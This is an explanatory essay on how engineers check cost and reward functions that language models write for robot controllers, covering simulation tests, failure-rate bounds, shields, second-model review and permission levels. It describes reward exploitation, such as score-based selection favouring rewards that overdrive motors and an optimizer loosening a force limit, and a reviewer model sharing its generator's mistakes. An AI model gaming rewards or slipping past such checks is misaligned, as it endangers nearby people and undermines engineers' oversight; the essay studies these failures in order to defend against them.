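*Context-aware LLM-based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulator to correct the rewards and constraints that GPT-4 writes for an MPC. If the simulated robot fails, GPT-4 receives a description of the failure and rewrites the reward, the constraints or the order of the steps. A numerical optimizer then fine-tunes the parameters, and the cycle repeats until further tuning brings almost no improvement. In one test, a simple robot arm had to push a box at a steady 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 divided the task into reaching the box and pushing it, and limited the contact force during the push. GPT-4 alone didn't find a suitable force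 limit. The numerical optimizer alone found one slowly, and the two together found one much faster.

This test measured success only by the box's speed. The force limit was supposed to keep the contact safe, but the optimizer tuned it to make the box move at the right speed. If a heavier box needed more force, the procedure could raise the limit as far as the task required. A simulation that helps choose safety limits therefore has to measure harm as well as success, and the tuning must not change the engineers' own limits.

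The formulas in the paper also have a sign error that a probe would catch. The printed reward for reaching the box is the squared distance between the arm and the box. The controller maximizes rewards, so this formula should make the arm move away from the box. The simulated arm did learn to push the box, so the error is probably only in the notation, but it is easy to make in a system that uses both costs and rewards.

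A stricter approval procedure comes from manufacturing. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, let a language model tune the controller of a production line that moves a continuous strip of material over driven rollers. Wrong tension can wrinkle or damage the strip. The software deploys new settings only if they meet three criteria in simulation:

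- The motor torques and their rates of change stay within limits.
- A combined score for tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
- The outputs stay within a tolerance of their targets even when the physical parameters of the simulated line vary within a set range.

If a proposal fails, the model has to revise it.

The first criterion contains no limit on tension, although tension is what damages the strip. The third limits it indirectly, but Li and colleagues don't publish the tolerance. The second criterion mixes units by squaring and adding an error in newtons, an overshoot in percent and a time in seconds. In their comparison, the controller they chose had a tracking error of 0.38 newtons, an overshoot of 16.3% and a settling time of 1.62 seconds, compared with 0.58 newtons, 13.9% and 1.18 seconds for an MPC. Unless the software rescales these numbers, switching to the MPC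 would lower the score from 16.4 to 14.0 and count as an improvement, even though the tracking error rises by half. Engineers should check the units in their acceptance tests as carefully as those in the generated cost.

### What passing the tests proves

Suppose that a cost function fails in an unknown fraction p of situations, and that the software tests it in n situations chosen at random. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

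```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n
```

The 60 collision-free corridor runs put an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. One failure in those 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 4.7/3,000, or 1.6 in a thousand.

A robot that passes people 200 times a day in a busy building could fail about once every five days and still be within the test's failure rate of one in a thousand. Simulated runs therefore can't replace the hard constraints.

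The bound also applies only to the kinds of situations in the sample and to the failures that the simulation records. Three thousand runs with adults walking along a corridor provide no evidence about a child who runs out of a doorway. If the simulation records only collisions, the bound doesn't cover a robot that frightens people by following them.

Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A cost that causes a collision in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without one. If the model submits four such costs in turn, the chance that at least one passes is 84%. Luu and colleagues let the model revise a rejected proposal, as do Li and colleagues. This is a sensible way to improve a proposal, but the software should limit the number of attempts and test the final version in new situations.

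Testing every new cost 3,000 times takes a lot of computing. The fastest corridor simulations by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues covered about 14 seconds of driving. If a simulator runs ten times faster than real time, 3,000 such runs take 70 minutes on one processor and 42 seconds on a hundred. The designer can instead test the whole system before release, with 3,000 different instructions and the costs the model writes for them. That bounds the failure rate for similar instructions, but the bound no longer applies once the model or the prompt changes.

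All of these figures assume that the simulator is accurate. Li and colleagues deliberately tested their method with an inaccurate one, using a second simulation with different parameters to stand in for the real production line. Its friction coefficient was 15, compared with 10 in the simulator used to approve the settings, and its spans between rollers were 1.2 metres instead of 1.0. The chosen controller's tracking error was 0.38 newtons in the first simulator but 2.36 on the simulated production line, about six times as large. After two rounds of adjustment, the error fell to 1.04 newtons, below the 1.62 of an MPC used for comparison.

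The adjustments worked despite the inaccurate simulator, which is encouraging. But the process needed data collected while the line was running badly, which a robot working among people can't safely provide. Li and colleagues claim that their simulation step ensures zero unsafe deployments, but they leave tests on physical equipment to future work. Without those tests, the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong.

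A simulator is least useful as a check when it uses the same prediction model as the MPC, because the planned and simulated motions then agree even if both are wrong. Engineers can make the test more demanding by varying friction, sensor delays and people's behaviour, as Li and colleagues do with the production line's physical parameters in their third criterion.

### Proving safety for a small set of commands

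Tests can cover only a sample of cases, because distances and speeds take infinitely many values and a generated program can have any length. If the model is limited to short commands in a fixed format, software can analyze every command the model could write.

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez do this for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates each instruction into 17 bits, which specify the feet that touch the ground now and next, the gait, one of 16 speeds, the turning direction, and whether to crouch or jump. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, the slope, the distance to obstacles and the battery level. There are 131,072 possible commands and about a million possible descriptions of the surroundings, which together make about 137 billion combinations. That is too many to test one by one on a robot, but the number is finite, so an algorithm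 can determine whether a set of rules can always hold. Symbolic methods speed this up by handling large groups of combinations at once.

The engineers write the rules in temporal logic. One rule limits the speed to level 3 on slippery ground, and another forbids jumping when the battery is nearly empty. Rules can also refer to the past, such as one that requires the robot to slow down after running fast. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings change in the worst way the engineers' assumptions allow. If the robot has a strategy that always satisfies the rules, the algorithm turns it into a shield, a small program that checks each command and replaces the unsafe ones. If no such strategy exists, the engineers find out before the robot moves.

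This guarantee holds whatever the language model writes, but it depends on accurate sensors and on the engineers' assumptions being correct, such as a limit on how much the slope can change in one step. If the terrain sensor reports dry ground on a sheet of ice, the shield lets the robot run. The shield also protects only against dangers its rules cover, so it doesn't protect people if it has no rule about them.

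The drawback is that the format can express very few instructions. The printed version has a single bit for turning left or right, so, read literally, it can't encode "straight ahead". It also has no code for an instruction like "stay where she can see you".

SafeTap checks commands, but designers can also limit the robot to a finite set of cost functions and check every one. The path-following cost of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues has five importance ratings, each a whole number from 0 to 10, which gives 161,051 combinations. If the probes for one combination take 10 milliseconds, a single processor can check every combination in about 27 minutes before the robot goes into service. While the robot is running, the software only has to look up the model's ratings in the list of approved combinations.

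Passing the probes doesn't prove that a combination is safe in every situation, because positions and speeds vary continuously. In a simple problem, however, allowing only a few values can make a complete proof possible. If the ratio of the weights in the passing example can only be 1, 2 or 3 and the target stays at 2 metres, the clearance can only be 1.0, 1.33 or 1.5 metres, whatever the instruction.

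### Review by a person or a second model

A person can recognize that the model misunderstood an instruction even when the generated cost passes every automatic test. Yu and colleagues point out that correcting a cost function requires understanding its code, so it is more useful to show the user the result of a simulated run, such as "The robot will pass people at 1.5 metres instead of 1.0 and arrive 4 seconds later." Ordinary software, not the model, should write this message from the simulation's numbers.

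If the robot asks for confirmation after every remark, users will soon get tired of it and approve without reading. The software can ask only when a cost fails a probe or substantially changes the motion.

A second language model can review generated costs without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose that 3% of generated costs are wrong and that the reviewer catches 90% of the errors. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, 0.3% of the costs are wrong and still pass. If a third of the errors come from misunderstandings that both models share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so 1.2% get through, four times as many.

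In the system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the first call to the model checks whether the current cost can satisfy a new instruction, which is already a kind of review. In a test with five instructions and three cost functions, the model made only two mistakes, both times requesting a new cost that wasn't needed. The researchers credit this result partly to the same model having written the code and its comments. This familiarity is a drawback in a reviewer, which may accept a comment such as "keep a safe distance from people" and overlook a reversed condition in the code below it.

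The software can remove the comments and rename the parameters before the second model reviews the cost. It can also withhold the user's instruction and ask the second model to describe the lowest-cost motion. If the answer is "the robot approaches the nearest person" and the user asked for more distance, the discrepancy is obvious. A reviewing model from another developer may share fewer mistakes with the model that wrote the cost, but only a test with deliberately faulty costs can show how many faults it catches.

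### Delays and the last accepted cost

The robot keeps using its old cost while the checks run. At its default corridor speed, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' robot covers 17 metres in the 7 seconds it takes to replace a cost. A 42-second simulation would add another 105 metres.

A long delay is acceptable when someone gives the robot a new task, but not when someone says, "You're too close." For urgent requests like this, the software can immediately apply a change that engineers approved in advance, such as a lower speed together with a higher clearance weight, and test the new cost afterwards. The limits and caps on individual parameters still apply.

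If a cost fails a check, the simplest response is to keep the last accepted one. The software has to store that cost's formula, weights, targets and compiled solver together. Otherwise it might combine the old formula with weights meant for the new one. It also has to tell the user that the request failed, because the robot will go on behaving as before.

The last accepted cost can become unsuitable when the surroundings change. A cost that passed its tests in an empty warehouse may be too aggressive in a hospital ward. The software should therefore record the conditions in which it tested each accepted cost. Outside those conditions, the robot should return to a cautious default that engineers have written and tested, or stop if stopping is safe.

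A cost can also pass every check and still perform badly on the real robot. Li and colleagues mention that their system prepares an automatic rollback but don't describe how it works. Their monitoring software reacts when performance differs from its normal level by more than twice the usual variation. It first requests new settings from the language model. If these don't help, it alerts the maintenance staff and keeps running the current controller until they repair the line. For a robot near people, the software should first restore the previous cost or the default, and only then request another attempt from the model.

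## Choosing how much freedom to give the model

Even with constraints, gates and checks in place, the designer must decide how much of the cost function the language model may write. Most of the direct evidence on what is lost by restricting the model to a template comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from a reward. In this work, a language model writes the reward as code, and researchers use that reward to train a policy, a neural network that chooses the robot's actions.

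### Free reward code compared with a template

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested free-form reward code on 29 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to pouring from a kettle with two five-fingered hands. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 reward functions per round. The software trained a policy on each function, scored the policy with a separate measure of success, and had GPT-4 improve the best reward. Five independent runs of five rounds each produced 400 rewards per task, and only the best of these counted as the result.

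The free code did at least as well as rewards written by experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. The researchers also rebuilt the 2023 template of Yu and colleagues, taking its terms from the experts' rewards where they could. The template did comparably well on simple tasks such as balancing the pole but much worse on complicated ones. For a running humanoid, the model filled in a torso height, a speed and a heading, and the policy did no better than one trained on the success measure alone. For the kettle, the template reached a success rate of 7%. That reward favoured moving both the kettle's spout and its handle towards the bucket's handle, so the low rate may be due as much to a poor choice of terms as to the template.

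The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the template. The template had 80 attempts per task and the free code had 400, although the free code was already ahead after 80. All the template's terms also had the same weight, whereas the engineers of the original system had chosen a different default for each. The equal weights may explain some of the gap.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the template's form from the effect of the model's mistakes. They deleted every `if`-`else` condition from expert-written rewards for six simulated manipulation tasks, which left a plain sum of terms. On three easier tasks (lifting a cube, moving one to a set position and turning a faucet), the sum did about as well as GPT-4's unrestricted code. It failed on the three harder tasks, even though experts had written every term. The conditions matter because they let a reward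 change between stages of a task.

When Xie and colleagues adapted the 2023 template itself, they could use it on only two of the six tasks. The template describes each object as a single point, but a robot needs the location of a chair's surface to push it.

These results are evidence against using a fixed sum of simple terms, but not against every template. Newer comparisons are mixed. Lu and colleagues' library of terms more than doubled the success rate of the model's first drafts, so a good library can help the model as well as restrict it. But when Cicek and colleagues had a robot arm flip a box, free code clearly beat the 2023 template.

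### Bad rewards that never reached a robot

In the reinforcement learning studies, a bad reward usually wasted only computing time. The free-form reward code in the 2023 study by Ma and colleagues started out worse than the experts' rewards and overtook them only after several rounds of selection. A robot that replaces its cost function within seconds has no time for those rounds, so it has to use the model's first draft.

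Xie and colleagues checked 200 first drafts for programming errors and found them in 13% of those written without an example and 10% of those written with one. Returning the error messages to the model reduced the rate to nearly zero, but error messages don't reveal when a program runs and rewards the wrong thing. People found such faults by watching videos of the trained policy. For instance, a simulated four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down, and the user corrected this before a new round of training.

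Results from reinforcement learning may also overstate the drawbacks of templates. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that templated rewards work well for many tasks with a well-designed MPC, which doesn't have to learn what its actions do by trial and error.

The scores in these studies are also weak evidence about harm. One generated reward for opening a cabinet door left out the final stage, in which the robot steadies the door, and still beat the expert's reward. In the 2023 study by Ma and colleagues, 20 people compared two running humanoids. One used the best-scoring reward. The other, trained with human comments, ran more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait, and a large majority preferred it.

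In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain how selecting rewards by score can favour unsafe ones. A simulated robot can often score higher by overdriving its motors, so the search tends to prefer rewards with no penalty on motor torque. Engineers could add that penalty afterwards, but if it is too large relative to the rest of the reward, the robot becomes overly cautious. The researchers instead prompted GPT-4 to consider stability, smoothness and other desirable behaviour.

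They tested the resulting policies on a real four-legged robot that had to run along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second:

| Reward and training | Average speed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instruction, fixed physics | 0 m/s | 0 m |
| Safety instruction, fixed physics | 1.21 m/s | 4.17 m |
| Safety instruction, physics varied by GPT-4 | 1.66 m/s | 4.64 m |
| Reward and physics variation designed by people | 1.32 m/s | 4.17 m |

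Varying friction, mass and other properties in simulation helps a policy work in the real world. The first two rows both lack this variation, so comparing them gives the fairest estimate of the safety instruction's effect. The difference is large, but the study appears to compare only one selected reward of each kind, so it doesn't show how often a reward written without the instruction would fail.

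Even the reward written with the instruction wasn't enough to keep the robot safe. In two further tests, the researchers kept that reward but gave GPT-4 poor guidance on how far to vary the physics. In each test, 15 of 16 policies made the real robot move jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motor controller's power protection, a limit outside the reward that stopped the robot.

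A safety instruction can also let the model decide whether it applies. The prompt that Cicek and colleagues use for their arm always requires a term for control effort, but requires a term for force or stability only "if relevant".

None of these studies measures both how many kinds of request a system can serve and how often it causes harm, and no other published study appears to either. A useful comparison would give the same few hundred requests to several versions of one robot, each giving the language model a different amount of freedom. Some requests should fall outside the template, and some should be harmful. The researchers would count completed tasks, collisions, cases of damage and people who felt threatened.

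### Five requests to one robot

In the absence of such a study, the robot passing a person shows what each level of freedom would permit. Suppose that the engineers have set these limits:

- With numbers only, the ratio of the clearance weight to the path weight stays between 1 and 3, the target clearance stays at 2 metres, and the reference speed can't exceed 1 metre per second.
- With a template, the model can also choose among terms and set their targets. One of the terms makes the robot follow a person.
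- With free code and protected constraints, the model can write any formula, but it can't change the minimum distance of 0.5 metres or the speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. These two limits also apply to the first two designs.
- With free code alone, the generated program can change both limits.

For the request about the laptop, the robot also has an arm and is holding a cup of water. No fixed constraint refers to spills. The table assumes that the sensors and the protected constraints work. Each cell shows whether the robot can serve the request and gives the worst outcome the design permits.

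| Request | Numbers only | Template | Free code, protected constraints | Free code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go slower" | Yes. Worst: about 1 m/s | Yes. Worst: 1.5 m/s, if the model omits the speed term | Yes. Worst: 1.5 m/s | Yes. Worst: the motors' top speed |
| "Keep 1.5 m away" | Yes, with a ratio of 3. Worst: a pass at 1.0 m | Yes. Worst: a pass at 0.5 m | Yes. Worst: a collision |
| "Follow the nearest person" | No. Worst: the robot stays on its route and passes at 1.0 m | Yes. Worst: it follows the wrong person at 0.5 m | Yes. Worst: it runs into someone |
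| "Keep the cup away from the laptop" | No. Worst: a ruined laptop | No, because it has no such term. Worst: a ruined laptop | Yes, if the robot can locate the laptop. Worst: a ruined laptop and an injured person |
| "Ignore the person" | Partly. Worst: a pass at 1.0 m | Partly. Worst: a pass at 0.5 m | Partly. Worst: a pass at 0.5 m | Yes. Worst: the robot drives into the person |

Removing the protection from the constraints makes the worst outcome more serious in every row, and the only request the robot then handles better is "Ignore the person", which it shouldn't carry out literally. But some reasonable requests need a looser limit. To hand someone a cup, for example, the robot has to come closer than 0.5 metres. Engineers can provide a separate, tested mode for this, with a much lower speed limit.

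The choice between a template and free code with protected constraints is harder. In the first three rows, the worst outcomes are the same, but they may not be equally likely. For example, the template's fixed terms rule out a reversed sign, while free code relies on the checks to catch it.

Strict limits on the cost function don't protect the laptop, because the worst outcome in every column is a ruined laptop. The first two designs can't express the precaution. Free code can, but if the precaution is a cost term, the optimizer may sacrifice it for a shorter route. The model should therefore add the precaution as a constraint, without being able to remove any of the fixed constraints.

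### Giving more permission only when a request needs it

The model doesn't need the same freedom for every request. In the navigation robot of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the model first checks whether the current cost function is sufficient for the instruction. If it isn't, the model writes a new one. Otherwise, it changes only weights and settings.

The same instruction can require different permissions depending on what the robot is doing. "Stick to the path" needs only new numbers when the robot is already following a path, but a new cost function when it is following a person.

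This routing reduces the number of generated costs. Suppose 1 request in 20 needs new code and 3% of generated costs are wrong. If the model wrote new code for all of 1,000 requests, about 30 costs would be wrong. With perfect routing, it would write 50 new costs, of which 1.5 would be wrong on average. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues report two unnecessary requests for new code, apparently out of 150 trials. At that rate, the model would write about 13 more costs, and the average number of wrong ones would rise to 1.9.

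The researchers call these two mistakes "over-conservative" because the robot still completes its task and only loses some time. For safety, though, they are the less cautious kind of mistake, because the model wrote code when a few numbers would have been enough.

Routing saves time and reduces errors, but it isn't a safety measure as long as the model chooses its own permission and nothing stricter happens when it chooses the larger one. To make it a safety measure, ordinary software has to grant each permission and apply stricter checks as the permission grows:

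| The model wants to | The software accepts | Before the change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change numbers | Listed parameters within their limits | The gate clips and smooths the values |
| Choose terms | Names from the library, with targets and weights | The software also checks required terms, probe states and feasibility |
| Write a formula | Arithmetic with listed variables | The software also simulates the result, and an authorized person approves it |
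| Change a fixed constraint | Nothing | Engineers change it offline and repeat the safety tests |

The model can still suggest a route, but a wrong suggestion no longer gives it any access. If the software has permitted only numbers and the reply contains a formula, it rejects the reply. The software can also base permission on who is asking and where the robot is. For example, a passer-by might be allowed to adjust the clearance, while only staff can request a new formula, and the robot must stand still in an empty area before activating it.

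Approval of a new formula must also cover later changes to its numbers, because limits that are safe for one formula can be unsafe for another. A weight ratio of 3 is harmless in the engineers' cost function, but if a generated cost function reverses the clearance term, the same ratio can send the robot across an open hall. The software should work out new limits for each new formula or keep the formula's numbers fixed.

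### The disagreement over free code

People who favour free code can argue that unforeseen requests are the whole reason for using a language model. If engineers could list everything people will ask for, a menu would be enough. When Ma and colleagues wanted a four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, there was no existing reward for the task that they could copy. The one GPT-4 wrote kept the real robot on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where a loose strap protected it from falls.

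Terms written by experts aren't always reliable either. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are suboptimal. In a few of the 2023 tasks, the generated reward tended to rise when the expert's reward fell, yet it produced much better policies than the expert's did. A template built from the experts' terms might well have excluded these rewards.

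A narrow template can also be dangerous, because the robot may leave out a precaution that the template can't express.

The case for narrow limits holds even if errors are rare. In the 2024 cost-writing test, one cost in 60 sent the robot towards the person it should avoid. At that error rate, a robot that received ten new costs a day would get a cost like this about once every six days. It would then approach everyone it met until somebody intervened. The optimizer would keep minimizing the formula even if people backed away, a reaction that a human assistant who had misheard an instruction would probably notice.

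Better optimizers make this problem worse because they reliably find motions that exploit a mistake in the cost function, where a weak optimizer may never find them. More computing power can therefore make a robot with a bad cost function more dangerous, even though it improves the robot's behaviour under a good one.

With a template, engineers have to foresee what people will ask for, while with free code they have to foresee what could go wrong and protect against it with constraints. Free code makes sense for an arm that sorts plastic blocks inside a locked cage, because many motions are useful and few harms are possible. A template is the better choice for a robot in a hospital corridor, which might need only a few kinds of motion but could harm people in many ways that no constraint describes.

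### Facts that should decide the choice

The robot's speed and force determine how much damage a mistake can do before somebody stops the robot. A 10-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 1.25 joules of kinetic energy. A 100-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has 112.5 joules, 90 times as much. Some robots can do serious harm even at low speed, for example by squeezing a hand or spilling hot oil.

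If people are nearby, the designer also has to consider how the robot's movements affect them. An engineer testing a robot in an empty hall can accept that it sometimes approaches the wrong target, but the same mistake can frighten a patient who hasn't agreed to take part in a test and may not be able to move away. If the robot works near people only during the day, the software can allow free code at night and return to the template in the morning.

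In some tasks, whether a failure can be undone matters more than how often it happens. An arm that drops a plastic block can pick it up and try again, so a cost function that fails three times in ten may be acceptable. The same failure rate is unacceptable when the arm is holding a patient's only blood sample. The designer should therefore set the model's permissions by task as well as by robot.

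Good constraints can justify giving the model more freedom, but only for the harms they cover. If engineers have tested the minimum distance with deliberately bad costs, they have evidence that the model can't make the robot hit a person whom the sensors detect, but not that it can't make the robot spill water or block an exit. If no constraint covers the most serious harm, engineers should write one or limit the model to a narrower permission.

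Human review justifies giving the model more freedom only if the reviewer can recognize the likely faults and has time to do so. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' 2026 system for cars shows the passenger only a description in everyday language, and the prompt forbids any mention of weights or parameters. The description lets a passenger notice that the model has misunderstood "I am feeling dizzy", but not that a weight is ten times too large. An engineer could find that error in the numbers or in a simulated run. Urgent requests leave no time for either kind of review.

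For a mobile robot among people, these facts usually favour a template with bounded numbers and fixed hard constraints. The model can still write free-form code offline. When someone makes a request that the template can't express, the robot tells them and stores the request. The model then writes several candidate terms, and the software tests them in simulation. Once engineers approve a term and set limits for its target and weight, they add it to the library.

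Xie and colleagues propose something similar for examples in the prompt. Experts start a collection of instructions with verified reward code, and generated code gradually extends it. In 2023, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 start from an expert's reward. On every task they tried, the result was better than both the expert's reward and the one GPT-4 produced from scratch. They suspect that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a formula. Engineers could therefore supply the variables, the constraints and a first version of the term, and have the model propose improvements.

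This process doesn't help the first person who makes an unusual request, because the new term may not be ready until the next day. In a warehouse or a hospital, that delay is often acceptable. A robot that explores a collapsed building can't wait, but it may have no people nearby except a trained operator, who can approve a new term before the robot uses it.
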